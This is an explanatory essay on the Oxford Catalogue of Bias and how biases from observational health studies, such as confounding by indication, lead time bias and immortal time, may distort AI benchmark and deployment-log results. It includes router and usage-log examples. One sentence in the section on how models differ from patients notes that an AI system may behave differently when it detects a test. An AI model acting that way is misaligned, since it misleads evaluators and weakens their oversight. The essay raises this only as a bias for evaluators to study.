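# The Catalogue of Bias and AI evaluation: which biases of observational health studies also distort benchmark, deployment and fairness results

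## The Catalogue of Bias and how epidemiologists classify errors

The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at the University of Oxford maintains the Catalogue of Bias, a free online reference work on how health research goes wrong. Each entry names and defines one systematic error, with an example from published research, an account of how much the error matters and some ways to prevent it. The editors write for medical researchers, health professionals and students, but the errors that epidemiologists have named, and in some cases measured, may also turn up in AI evaluation. Much of what people believe about AI systems rests on logs of which model people chose to use, votes by volunteers, incidents that somebody happened to report and records of past decisions. Epidemiologists, who study disease and its causes in whole populations, have learned to distrust these kinds of data.

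In epidemiology, "bias" means a systematic error rather than prejudice, as it often does in everyday English. The error comes from how researchers gather, measure, analyse or report their data, and it pushes the result away from what a sound study would find. Enlarging a study reduces random error but not bias, so a very large biased study gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In 2018 Aronson, a clinical pharmacologist at the Oxford centre, compared fifteen published definitions of the word. Ten make it clear that the error is systematic, but only two include the fact that it can run in either direction. Aronson rightly thought this important to stress, because a reader who assumes that bias always makes a treatment look better will sometimes correct a result the wrong way.

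### Why observational studies can mislead

In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people but do not decide who gets which treatment. That depends on the patients, their doctors or their circumstances. Epidemiologists call the factor whose effect they are studying, such as a drug or a habit, the exposure. The result they measure, such as recovery or death, is the outcome. In a cohort study, they follow exposed and unexposed people forward in time and compare their outcomes. In a case-control study, they start with people who have a disease and people who do not, then look back to see how many in each group had the exposure.

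In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so people who are healthier or more careful than average tend to be spread evenly across the groups. A difference in outcome then comes from the treatment or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), the paper from which the Catalogue descends, gives an example of a cohort study and a randomised trial that disagree about whether exercise protects people who have survived a heart attack. In the cohort study, 7 of the 66 survivors who joined a graduated exercise programme had another attack, compared with 18 of the 64 who did not join. Epidemiologists often express such a result as an odds ratio, the odds of the outcome among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people. Here it is (7 ÷ 59) ÷ (18 ÷ 46), or 0.30.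 A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so 0.30 looks like strong protection. The later randomised trial assigned 387 survivors to endurance training and 366 to recreational activities too gentle to have a training effect. There were 28 further attacks in the training group and 21 in the other, an odds ratio of 1.28.

The trial does not show that training did harm, since chance could easily produce a difference of seven attacks. Chance may also account for some of the gap between the studies, because the cohort had only 25 further attacks. Sackett attributed the rest to people who join an exercise group already being healthier than people who do not. Researchers can try to allow for this by matching joiners with similar non-joiners, but Sackett doubted that anyone knew enough about why people join to do it reliably.

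According to Heneghan (2018), who opened the Catalogue's launch event, Sackett emailed a few colleagues about four weeks before his death in 2015 to ask whether he should have paid more attention to propensity scores. A propensity score estimates a patient's chance of getting a treatment from the patient's recorded characteristics. Researchers can use these scores to compare patients who were about equally likely to get the treatment, but those patients may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

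Randomisation also fails if the people running a trial can see the allocation list. Iain Chalmers, who spoke at the same event for the James Lind Library, an online collection on the fair testing of treatments, described a doctor who looks at the list on the wall, sees which treatment comes next, and decides not to enter the patient. Chalmers also gave an example of a treatment that needed no trial. In 1801 the surgeon Astley Cooper pierced the eardrums of people with one type of deafness, and they could suddenly hear. Bias is unlikely to explain such a dramatic effect, but it is a serious alternative explanation when the effect is modest, as most are.

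### Sackett's list

Sackett, a clinical epidemiologist who later founded the Oxford centre, wrote the paper for a symposium on case-control studies, which were cheap, quick and increasingly popular. In a sample of articles from three leading medical journals, their share rose from 2% to 8% between 1956 and 1976, while the share of cohort studies fell from 30% to 15%. The paper's appendix is the first draft of a catalogue of biases that JoAnne Chiavetta, a graduate student, had started. Sackett sorted its 56 entries by the stage of research at which the error occurs.

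| Stage of research | Entries | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reading up on the field | 5 | One-sided reference bias: authors cite only work that supports their position |
| Specifying and selecting the sample | 22 | Volunteer bias: people who come forward differ from those who do not, and tend to be healthier |
| Carrying out the treatment or exposure | 5 | Contamination bias: members of the control group get the treatment by accident |
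| Measuring exposures and outcomes | 13 | Expectation bias: observers record what they expected to see |
| Analysing the data | 5 | Data dredging bias: analysts look for any association at all, with no prior hypothesis |
| Interpreting the analysis | 6 | Correlation bias: readers equate correlation with causation |
| Publishing the results | 0 | None |

The last row is empty because Sackett put the habits of authors and editors, such as their preference for positive results, under reading up on the field. Those habits affect which results later researchers can read.

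The paper is also the source of a second number, 35, which often appears beside the 56. The 35 are the 22 entries on sampling and the 13 on measurement, all of which are included in the 56. The history page of the Catalogue of Bias links the 35 to clinical trials, but Sackett's paper is about case-control and cohort studies.

Sackett discussed nine of the 35 biases in more detail, and his figures show how large these errors can be and that they can exaggerate or understate an association. One example comes from the Framingham study, a long-running follow-up of residents of a Massachusetts town. Men whose cholesterol was in the top quarter at the start had 2.40 times the odds of developing coronary heart disease. When the investigators instead compared men who already had the disease at a later examination with men who did not, the ratio fell to 1.16. They suggested that the patients had become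 more careful about their diet after falling ill, so their cholesterol no longer reflected its earlier level.

The other example concerns oestrogen taken after the menopause and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, bleeding leads to tests, and tests find cancers that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. In patients from a tumour registry, the odds ratio was 9.8. Among patients at the same institution who had all undergone one of two procedures that would reveal such a cancer, it was 1.7. The lower figure can't be treated as the corrected one, because Sackett left open whether restricting the comparison this way goes too far. Later research confirmed that oestrogen taken alone causes this cancer.

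Sackett judged the measurement errors among these nine biases easier to prevent than the sampling errors. Interviewers can work without knowing who has the disease, and researchers can set their criteria in advance or check what people report against an independent record. Sampling errors are harder to prevent because the people who would reveal them are often missing from the data. High response rates help (the convention was at least 80%), but for some sampling errors Sackett saw no solution except a different study.

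Sackett ended with four proposals for research. One, which he volunteered to do, was to continue developing an annotated catalogue of biases. Each entry would have a useful definition, a referenced example showing the size and direction of the error, and any existing preventive measures. Another was to measure how often biases occur and how much they matter. He thought methodologists had neglected this, since thirty years had passed between the first description of a bias that affects studies of hospital patients and its first demonstration in real data. He also proposed setting standards for case-control studies and systematically comparing their results with those of randomised trials on the same questions.

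### The Oxford collaboration

The collaboration that produced the current Catalogue began with a meeting in Bristol in June 2017. The team brought about 100 candidate biases drawn from Sackett's paper, later lists and the work of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews clinical trials. They split into three groups and wrote entries to a common template. The first pages went online in December 2017, and the Catalogue launched in Oxford on 17 January 2018 with 25 entries.

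The editors, Carl Heneghan and David Nunan, had practical reasons for the project. Nunan teaches evidence-based medicine and had struggled to find examples that would persuade students that biases change results. Heneghan often commented on new research for the press and was tired of explaining the same faults each time, so he wanted a page he could point to instead.

The template closely follows what Sackett asked for. According to the Catalogue of Bias, each entry has a definition, background, one or more examples from clinical evidence, a section on impact, preventive steps and sources. The *Affiliation bias* entry, for example, covers people judging research by its authors' institution or country rather than its methods. One of its examples comes from an ecology journal where reviewers saw the authors' names on some papers but not on others. Authors from richer countries were 28% more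 likely than authors from poorer ones to be invited to revise and resubmit when their names were visible, but the difference was only 4% when names were hidden. The entry recommends anonymous review, which follows directly from the experiment.

Not every entry has evidence this strong. "Hot stuff bias", a name the editors took from Sackett, is the temptation to publish weak results because a topic is fashionable. Nunan told the launch audience that nobody had formally investigated its effect on results. The editors include errors they think are worth knowing about, whether or not anyone has measured them.

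The Catalogue grew quickly at first and then slowly. The editors added 24 entries in the fifteen months after the launch, bringing the total to 49 in April 2019, and 18 more over the next six and a half years. Heneghan, in *From Professor David Sackett to today*, counted 65 entries on 2 December 2025, at the start of a two-day meeting near Warwick where the team hoped to add ten more. Later that month Aronson (2025), in *When I use a word... Lists of biases and a catalogue*, a BMJ article, put the total at 67, the latest published count. The pandemic interrupted the team's meetings, which resumed only in 2025, and money has been short.

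### Rival lists

Other researchers have made their own lists, several of which Aronson compared, and the totals differ a good deal. Delgado-Rodríguez and Llorca listed 69 biases in 2004, in four groups: information bias, selection bias, confounding, and errors in carrying out an intervention. A year later Choi and Pak listed 48 for questionnaires alone, which they divided into faults in single questions, in the questionnaire as a whole, and in how people administer it.

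The largest total comes from *Science mapping analysis characterizes 235 biases in biomedical research* (Chavalarias and Ioannidis, 2010). The researchers ran text-mining software over 17,265,924 items in PubMed, the main database of medical literature, and worked with 235 terms for bias. Forty of those terms each appeared in the title or abstract of more than 100 articles. The study counted terms and did not aim to define biases, so its total does not show that medicine has 235 distinct biases or that Sackett missed 179 of them.

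Nobody seems to have settled how many distinct biases there are. In 2019 the Oxford editors had about 250 potential entries on their full list. By December 2025 Heneghan put the list at just over 100, while Aronson counted about 150 by combining the published catalogues. Much of the variation must come from decisions about which names are synonyms. Kopec and Esdaile complained in *Bias in case-control studies. A review* (1990) that different authors used different terms for essentially the same bias.

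A more recent paper, *Biases in Scientific Inquiry* (Shaw, Fernández Pinto and Wilholt, 2026), suggests why the problem persists. It found that researchers tell biases apart by five different criteria: mechanism, effect, content, stage and feature. If one author names an error after its cause and another names it after the stage at which it occurs, the same error gets two valid names.

The Catalogue's entries often overlap or mix biases with their causes. Its list of *Biases* has separate entries for adherence bias and compliance bias, but both describe what happens when people who stick to a treatment differ from people who do not. The list also includes "lack of blinding", which is a feature of a trial's design that allows other errors. The figure of 67 is a count of web pages, so it is a poor guide to how many separate things can go wrong in a study.

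### The main families of error

Because the lists are long, textbooks usually group biases into a few families. Kopec and Esdaile cite two standard classifications, both of which use selection bias, information bias and confounding. The idea of a collider came into common use later and overlaps with these families.

**Confounding** occurs when the effect of an exposure is mixed with the effect of something else that influences both the exposure and the outcome. Heart attack survivors in better health are probably more likely to keep up an exercise programme, and also more likely to avoid a second attack whether or not they exercise. Sackett's appendix cites a study in which the high-risk patients were the ones who quit. Epidemiologists call it confounding by indication when the reason for choosing a treatment itself affects the outcome.

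**Selection bias** arises when inclusion in the data depends on factors related to the exposure and the outcome, or when the people included differ from the target population that the researchers want to describe. In a postal survey of American veterans, 85% of non-smokers but only 67% of cigarette smokers replied within 30 days. If the researchers had written to equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers and stopped collecting replies after 30 days, smokers would have made up 44% of the replies instead of half.

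**Information bias** is an error in measuring or recording the exposure or the outcome. Sackett's example is a study of mothers whose pregnancies had ended in fetal death or malformation. Of these mothers, 28% reported taking drugs that the researchers could not trace in earlier interviews or health records, compared with 20% of mothers whose pregnancies had ended normally. A study that relied on memory would have made the drugs look more dangerous than they were.

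A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Studying only cases in which that effect occurred can create an association between its causes where none exists, or distort one that does. The standard example is the "obesity paradox". The Catalogue of Bias' *Collider bias* entry cites an American health survey in which obesity was associated with a higher risk of death in the whole cohort (risk ratio 1.24) but a lower risk among people with cardiovascular disease (0.79). Obesity is one cause of cardiovascular disease, and some of the other causes are more deadly. Patients who are not obese must have developed the disease from another cause, so obese patients can appear to be at lower risk by comparison. According to the entry, it is still disputed whether this explains the whole paradox.

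These families overlap. Some selection bias is collider bias under an older name, because selecting a sample can mean looking only at cases in which a common effect occurred. The Catalogue's editors illustrate collider bias with the same hospital figures that Sackett used in 1979 for "admission rate bias", which has its own entry.

### How the editors group the entries

By 2019 the alphabetical list had become hard to use, since readers had to know the name of a bias to find it. In April that year, Aronson, Badenoch and colleagues described the team's first attempt at a classification in a blog post, *A taxonomy of biases in healthcare research*. They began with two top-level classes, selection bias and information bias, but soon found problems. Observer bias and reporting bias, for instance, both count as information bias, yet each has further biases beneath it. Definitions also overlapped,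 and the same bias could have different effects or remedies in different types of study. The aim was to help visitors find the right page, and the team wrote that "we are not trying to organise biases systematically".

*A taxonomy of biases* (February 2020) describes how Aronson, Badenoch and colleagues tried a tree diagram, a sunburst chart and an unreadable timeline before settling on the stage of a study as the starting point for classifying biases. The resulting table in the Catalogue of Bias, the *Big Table O'Bias*, has four stages: conceptualisation, selection, conduct and reporting. Sackett organised biases in a similar way in 1979. Arranging biases by stage suits researchers who are planning a study and want to know what to watch for at each step. The word "taxonomy" overstates what the table does, because biologists expect a taxonomy to give each species one place, and the editors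 never promised to give each bias only one.

The treatment of confounding shows how loose the scheme is. In the 2019 post, Aronson and colleagues decided that confounding can result from one or more biases, such as selection bias, which makes it a consequence of bias more than a kind of bias. Yet the Big Table lists confounding by indication in its conceptualisation column. Delgado-Rodríguez and Llorca had made confounding one of their four main groups, and the classifications that Kopec and Esdaile cite treat it as a separate family.

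The textbook separation is safer for anyone analysing data, because the remedies conflict. A confounder influences both the exposure and the outcome, and researchers who have measured it should adjust for it by comparing people who are alike in that respect. A collider is an effect of both, and adjusting for it introduces an error. An entry's name and its column in the Big Table don't show whether a variable is a confounder or a collider. To find out, the Catalogue of Bias recommends drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

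## How to test whether a health-research bias applies to AI evaluation

A bias that epidemiologists named in studies of patients may have no counterpart in studies of AI models, or may work differently there. Several groups have already applied lists of biases, including the Catalogue, to other fields. Those working on AI mostly wanted to help people build better systems rather than judge whether a result about a system is sound.

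### Earlier adaptations

The most systematic transfer was to environmental research, not AI. *Potential types of bias when estimating causal effects in environmental research* (Konno, Gibbons and colleagues, 2024) pooled the Catalogue with 11 other publications, including Sackett's paper, and merged names that the sources gave as synonyms, which left 206 biases. One researcher judged whether each could affect an estimate of cause and effect and whether it was relevant to the environment, and a second checked the decisions. The paper kept 121 biases and dropped 85. It dropped 53 because they had no bearing on estimating effects, 31 because they had no bearing on the environment (many were specific to diagnosis or medical treatment), and one, "culture bias", because its description was too thin to judge.

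Each bias could only pass or fail, even though the definitions of some that passed had changed. Konno and colleagues reworded the definitions to cover "subjects or areas" instead of patients. Their version of the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know researchers are watching, also includes animals. A pass-or-fail result does not record such changes, so a test for AI evaluation needs a third answer for biases that apply only after their definitions are changed.

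The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Self-Assessment* lists the Catalogue as one of its four sources. The Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, wrote it for research teams who want to manage bias in their own projects and explain the limits of their models. It briefly defines each bias and gives questions for the team to discuss, with the biases grouped by the project stage where each is likely to matter most.

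The Institute's Turing Commons project also produced a set of bias cards. *Bias Types in ML Pipeline*, an online guide to assessing fairness, lists ten social biases, six statistical and eight cognitive. Some names, such as chronological bias and wrong sample size bias, also appear on the health lists. Others are specific to AI, such as "training-serving skew", a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. Recall bias, collider bias and lead time bias are missing. The headings also differ from the epidemiologists' families, with selection bias under "social" and confounding under "statistical".

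In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, 2022), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues use three different categories of bias: systemic, statistical and human. They discuss testing and evaluation at length, alongside datasets and human factors, but their main concern is that AI systems may treat people unfairly or harm them. They want evaluators to find biased systems. Readers of evaluation results also need to know whether the evaluation itself was biased.

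Russo and Vidal (2024) describe Doc-BiasO in *Leveraging Ontologies to Document Bias in Data*. They built it mainly from research on fairness in machine learning, and also drew on the NIST categories. Doc-BiasO is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can read, with 389 classes of concept. It links each bias to a way of measuring it, the kind of system where it occurs and the harm it may do. Russo and Vidal designed it for documenting data and systems, and their definition of bias includes prejudice.

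*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated a tool for assessing models that predict health outcomes, whether the developers used traditional statistics or machine learning. In the 2019 version, reviewers could use the same questions to rate "risk of bias" in both the development and the evaluation of a model. The update has 16 questions about the quality of development and 18 about the risk of bias in evaluation. Separating the two makes sense because a sound evaluation can correctly show that a model is poor.

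### Names, domains and diagrams

Many methodologists would start from a few broad domains, such as confounding or the measurement of outcomes, rather than from named biases, because the names overlap so much and checking a study against each one takes so long. Konno and colleagues sorted their 121 biases into 11 domains and found that 86 (71%) belonged in more than one. Every bias fitted at least one domain, so a reviewer who works through the 11 domains covers the whole list with much less effort.

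ROBINS-I is a widely recommended tool of this kind for studies of treatments without randomisation. The latest draft, by Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, has six domains:

- confounding
- classification of the interventions
- selection of participants
- missing data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

Reviewers assess one numerical result at a time, because two estimates from the same study can have different faults. They answer set questions in each domain, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating, from low to critical risk of bias. Reviewers can override the rating if they give a reason, and can also record the expected direction of the error. Even the best rating for confounding includes a caveat about uncontrolled factors.

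These tools can't simply replace the Catalogue in AI evaluation. ROBINS-I is for studies that follow people over time and compare the effects of health interventions, and PROBAST+AI is for health prediction models. Neither has questions written for votes on chatbot answers or for reports of AI incidents. Some of their questions would still be useful. Moons and colleagues, for example, ask whether the developers kept the data used to build a model separate from the data used to test it, which matters for any AI model.

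Named biases are also better than domains at helping reviewers think of possible errors. The ROBINS-I guidance tells reviewers to list the important confounders and says that this takes knowledge of the subject. A named bias with a worked example supplies some of that knowledge. Someone who has read about confounding by indication will probably ask why a user chose one model over another, but the heading "confounding" may not prompt the question. Domain-based tools also use named biases. The second version of ROBINS-I (2024) added questions about immortal time, an error epidemiologists had already named. Konno and colleagues, who favour domains, also want each domain to contain questions that prompt reviewers to think of particular biases.

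Unlike a bias's name or domain, a causal diagram can settle whether the error can occur in a new setting, provided the bias is defined precisely enough to draw. Formal definitions exist for confounding, selection bias and measurement bias, and Konno and colleagues call for more, partly because they would expose duplicates. A diagram contains only what somebody thought to put in it, so it seems best to use the names of biases to find possible errors and then use diagrams to decide whether they apply.

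### The test

The following test is new, although its parts are not. It takes one Catalogue entry and one kind of AI evidence at a time.

1. Name the unit, exposure, outcome and target population of the AI study, and its estimand, which is the exact quantity it is trying to measure.
2. Draw a causal diagram of the bias as it occurs in medicine.
3. Ask whether each variable and each arrow exists in the AI case.

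The router example in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) suits the first step. A router is software that sends each user's request to one of several large language models, balancing answer quality against cost. The unit is a request, the exposure is the model that receives it, and the outcome is how good the result is. The target population is all requests that reach the router. The estimand is E[Y(a)], the average outcome Y if every request had gone to model a.

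The router's log provides a different quantity, E[Y | A = a], which is the average outcome among the requests that did go to model a. Using 1 for a larger model and 0 for a smaller one, the bias in a simple comparison of the two is:

(E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]) − (E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)])

The first bracket is the difference in success rates in the log, and the second is the difference caused by the choice of model. Suppose that half of all requests are hard. The larger model succeeds on 60% of hard requests and 90% of easy ones, and the smaller model on 30% and 80%. If each model handled every request, the larger would succeed 75% of the time and the smaller 55%, so the larger is better by 20 percentage points. If the router instead sends all the hard requests to the larger model and all the easy ones to the smaller, the success rates in the log will be 60% for the larger model and 80% for the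 smaller. The larger model then looks worse by 20 points, so the bias is −20 − 20 = −40 points.

This is confounding by indication. In medicine, the diagram has arrows from the severity of the illness to both the choice of treatment and recovery. With the router, difficulty takes the place of severity, and both arrows exist. If a researcher instead gives every request to both models, difficulty no longer affects which model gets it, so the first arrow disappears. The verdict on a bias may therefore differ from one kind of evidence to another.

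Other families of bias need different diagrams. For an information bias, the diagram shows both the true value and the recorded value, with an arrow into the recorded value from whatever distorts it. For a selection bias, the diagram includes a variable for whether a case is included in the data.

There are three possible verdicts:

- The entry carries over unchanged if every variable has a direct counterpart, every arrow exists and the medical remedy still works.
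- It carries over in altered form if the error can still arise but involves a different kind of variable, runs in a different direction or needs a different remedy.
- It does not carry over if the definition requires a variable or an arrow that the AI case lacks.

If an entry's definition is vague, people may draw different diagrams for it and reach different verdicts, so they should state the definition they used. A diagram also doesn't show how large an error is. The effect an arrow represents may be real but too small to matter, and only data can show whether it is.

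### Writing down the trial

The first step is easy to do carelessly because logs are not recorded to answer a particular question. Epidemiologists use target trial emulation for this. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in two stages. Researchers first write down the randomised trial that would answer their question, using only variables in their data. They then match each part of that trial to the data and adjust for confounding. The table applies the first stage to one of the paper's medical examples and to the router.

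| Part of the trial | Surgery for lung cancer | Choice between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Elderly people with a new diagnosis | Every request that reaches the router in a given month |
| What the trial compares | Surgery within six months, or no surgery | The larger model, or the smaller one |
| Assignment | At random, at diagnosis | At random, when the request arrives |
| Start of follow-up | Diagnosis | Arrival of the request |
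| Outcome | Death | Success or failure on the task |
| Estimand | Difference in survival if everyone had one treatment or the other | Difference in success rate if every request went to one model or the other |

In a good trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide at a moment epidemiologists call time zero. Analysts of existing records have to choose these moments afterwards, and they often choose badly. In the lung cancer example, an analyst might look ahead and group patients by whether they had surgery within six months. Patients who died waiting for an operation would then count as deaths without surgery, while everyone in the surgery group would have survived at least until the operation. This guaranteed survival is called "immortal time", and ROBINS-I now includes questions about it.

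Immortal time can change a result greatly. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups, and a figure below 1 favours the treatment, so the analysis appeared to show a major benefit. When the researchers designed the analysis like a trial, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the result of a real trial.

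An analyst could make a similar mistake with a request log. Suppose a system tries a small model first and passes the request to a larger one if the answer fails a check. An analyst who assigns each request to the model that finished it will count the small model's successes but assign every request that failed the check to the larger model. Writing down the trial prevents this because it fixes each request's assignment when the request arrives.

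Another common mistake is to include people who are already taking a treatment, because those it harmed early may have stopped taking it or died. An observational study of hormone therapy found a lower risk of heart disease among users, but a later trial found a higher risk. Other researchers then used the observational data to compare women who were starting the therapy with women who were not, and found an increase similar to the trial's.

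*Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one bias caused by their design. The 2026 article gives a figure of over 75%, apparently for the same sample.

Target trial emulation does not deal with confounding or poor measurement by itself. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. The best evidence on how well the method works comes from Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026). Their *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compared 106 emulations with the trials they were meant to match. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62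 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design more closely. This is encouraging but far from perfect agreement, and 99 of the 106 pairs concerned drugs, so the figures may not hold for AI systems. Writing down the target trial is still worth doing in AI evaluation, where evaluators may find that they can run the trial itself.

### How models differ from patients

An evaluator can give the same request to every model, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the same starting point after one treatment and then try another. In the notation above, Y(1) and Y(0) are both observable for the same unit, so differences between requests cannot confound the comparison. This is probably the greatest advantage AI evaluators have over epidemiologists. The advantage is smaller for long conversations, because what a user types next depends on the previous answer.

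Evaluators can also copy a model and reset it. If they clear its memory, nothing from one test affects the next, and the model does not age, leave the study or skip treatment. Entries about patients who drop out or ignore instructions therefore mostly do not apply when only a model is being tested, though they can still apply to the people who use it. However, every run of a model shares the same faults, so ten thousand runs provide a lot of information about that model but are not equivalent to a sample of ten thousand patients. A claim about AI models in general needs a sample of different models.

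Changes over time cause more problems in AI evaluation than in most drug studies. A drug usually keeps the same composition for years, while a developer may replace a model within weeks and keep the product's name. A log may then record two different models as the same exposure. Frauen and colleagues point out that models, users and tasks all change together. If one model's results come from March and another's from May, the users may have become more skilled by May or moved on to harder tasks. Konno and colleagues list the error of comparing results from different periods as non-contemporaneous control bias. The usual remedy is to compare groups over the same period, which works only while both models are available.

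An AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Patients change their behaviour when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect), but a drug does not react to being studied. In AI evaluation the exposure is the AI system, which can react, so hiding the test from users would not prevent this bias.

### Lead time bias, an entry that fails

The Catalogue of Bias' *Lead time bias* entry describes an error in studies of screening, where earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if patients live no longer. Suppose a cancer would cause symptoms when a patient is 72 and kill the patient at 75. If doctors diagnose it from the symptoms, the patient survives for three years after diagnosis. If screening finds it at 69 and treatment makes no difference, the patient still dies at 75 but has survived for six years after diagnosis.

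The entry's main example is a study of women aged 80 or over who had breast cancer. Five-year survival was 82% among those who had no mammograms in the five years before diagnosis, 88% among those who had them irregularly and 94% among those who had them regularly. Critics replied that lead time would produce a difference in this direction even if screening saved no lives. Healthier women are also more likely to attend screening, which is a separate source of bias. In a survey of 297 primary care doctors, 76% wrongly took better survival as evidence that screening works. Screening trials avoid lead-time bias by measuring time from randomisation, or by comparing the number of deaths in a fixed period.

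The diagram has an arrow from screening to the date of diagnosis and another from that date to measured survival, which is the date of death minus the date of diagnosis. It doesn't need an arrow from screening to death. The bias can occur only if a condition begins before anyone detects it and leads to a later event, and researchers measure the time from detection to that event.

In most AI evaluation, the unit is a request or a task and the outcome is a success, a failure or a rating. There is no equivalent of disease onset, and nobody measures survival. The nearest counterpart is a fault in a model that people are already using. A fault can exist before anyone finds it, and more testing can find it sooner. If a company reported the average time between finding a fault and the first harm it caused, extra testing would lengthen that time even if it prevented no harm. But success rates, votes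 and incident counts are not measured from the time a problem is detected.

Lead time bias does not carry over to evaluations that score models on requests or tasks. It would arise in its original form in a study of whether an AI tool for reading mammograms helps patients live longer, because that would be a medical study of screening, with patients as the units and survival as the outcome. The Catalogue's advice would apply to such a study unchanged.

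## Usage logs in which people choose the model

Companies that run AI systems hold large deployment logs of real use, in which nobody assigned users to a model. People choose a model for a reason, so simply comparing how often each model succeeded is open to confounding by indication, the error in the router example.

### Confounding by indication in medicine

According to the Catalogue of Bias entry *Confounding by indication*, this bias distorts the association between a treatment and an outcome when the reason for giving the treatment, called the indication, is the true cause of the outcome. One of the entry's examples is an observational study in which children who had taken paracetamol were more likely to develop asthma and eczema later. Children often take paracetamol for a fever or an infection, and those early illnesses, rather than the drug, may raise the risk of asthma. The study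 also relied on questionnaires, so mistakes in parents' memories may have added a separate error.

The definition is slightly too narrow, because the indication need not be the only cause of the outcome. A treatment can work while the reason for giving it hides part of the benefit. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 observational studies of influenza vaccine. In most, vaccinated people had more chronic illnesses, which made them more likely to die or go into hospital. A raw comparison therefore made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

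The reviewers found a high risk of this error in 17 of the 23 studies. In the studies that counted deaths from any cause, adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimated benefit by 12% on average (95% confidence interval 7% to 17%). The 12% is a ratio of odds ratios, not percentage points, so a raw odds ratio of 0.60, for example, would fall to about 0.54. The Catalogue's summary of the review reverses the pattern. It describes people with chronic diseases as less likely to have the vaccine, which would make the vaccine look better, not worse.

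The opposite error occurred in five of the studies, three of which also had confounding by indication. In these five, vaccinated people were healthier in some respects than unvaccinated people, which Remschmidt and colleagues call healthy vaccinee bias. They looked for it outside the influenza season, when the virus hardly circulates and the vaccine should have no effect. Nine studies still found a significant effect in those months after adjustment, which must have come from differences between the two groups. The reviewers concluded that researchers should stop using administrative databases and broad outcomes such as death from any cause to measure the vaccine's effect.

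An evaluator could run a similar check on an AI log if an outage forced every request onto one model for a day. If users who normally choose the large model still succeeded more often that day than users who normally choose the small one, the gap could not come from the model.

### Channelling bias

The Catalogue of Bias has a separate entry for a closely related bias, *Channelling bias*, which it describes as a distortion that occurs when prescribers steer patients with a particular prognosis towards one treatment rather than another. Petri and Urquhart (1991), in *Channeling bias in the interpretation of drug effects*, stress that the drugs have similar indications but the patients differ. They add that the advantages claimed for a new drug can channel it to people who already have particular health problems.

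The Catalogue's example is meloxicam, an arthritis drug that doctors believed was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. They often gave it to patients already at high risk of stomach bleeding, and its users then seemed to bleed more. When researchers adjusted for this earlier risk, the apparent excess shrank, and the newer class of drugs was associated with less bleeding.

Confounding by indication occurs when one group has a reason for the treatment that the other group lacks. With channelling, both groups have the same illness and could have taken either drug, but one group was likely to do worse whichever drug they took. Channelling fits the definition of confounding better than that of selection bias, where the Catalogue lists it, because prognosis influences both the treatment and the outcome, and the error can arise even when nobody is missing from the data.

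In AI logs, the type of task corresponds roughly to the indication, and the difficulty of a request within that type corresponds to the prognosis. Task type confounds a comparison when users pick one model for programming and another for help with homework. Difficulty confounds it when users program with both models but save the worst bugs for the larger one. The distinction is useful because comparing models within one type of task removes confounding by task type but can leave confounding by difficulty. It rarely changes the analysis, though, since the diagrams are the same.

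### How people choose models

Anthropic's March report *Learning curves* (2026) covers a week's use of three classes of Claude model. Opus is the most capable and costs the most per unit of text, while Sonnet is the default. Among paying users of the Claude.ai website, Opus accounted for 51% of all use, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Its share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the occupation that normally does the task. Among developers who reach the models through their own software, it rose by 2.8 points.

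These preferences are fairly weak. If computing and educational tasks were equally common, and success rates on them differed by 20 points, a split of 55% to 45% would bias a raw comparison of Opus with the other models by only about 2 points. The choice of product matters much more. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, but 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. Under the same assumptions, that difference would bias the comparison by about 10 points.

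Anthropic faced a related problem when it compared products rather than models. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, but the better models in Claude Code might have explained the difference. Among conversations that all used Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Epidemiologists have long restricted comparisons in this way to control confounding, and the method works here because the log records which model answered.

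Users also differ. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, then rose to 4 when it also adjusted for the model, country and type of use. (Claude judged the success of its own conversations, so grading errors are a separate problem.) If experienced users also choose the larger model more often, their skill will make it look better than it is. Choosing it more often for difficult requests has the opposite effect. Both biases can be present in one log, as in the three vaccine studies, so an analyst can't assume that the comparison always favours the smaller model.

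In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared agents on 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project's maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features. Without adjustment for task type, an agent that mostly wrote documentation would look good for that reason alone.

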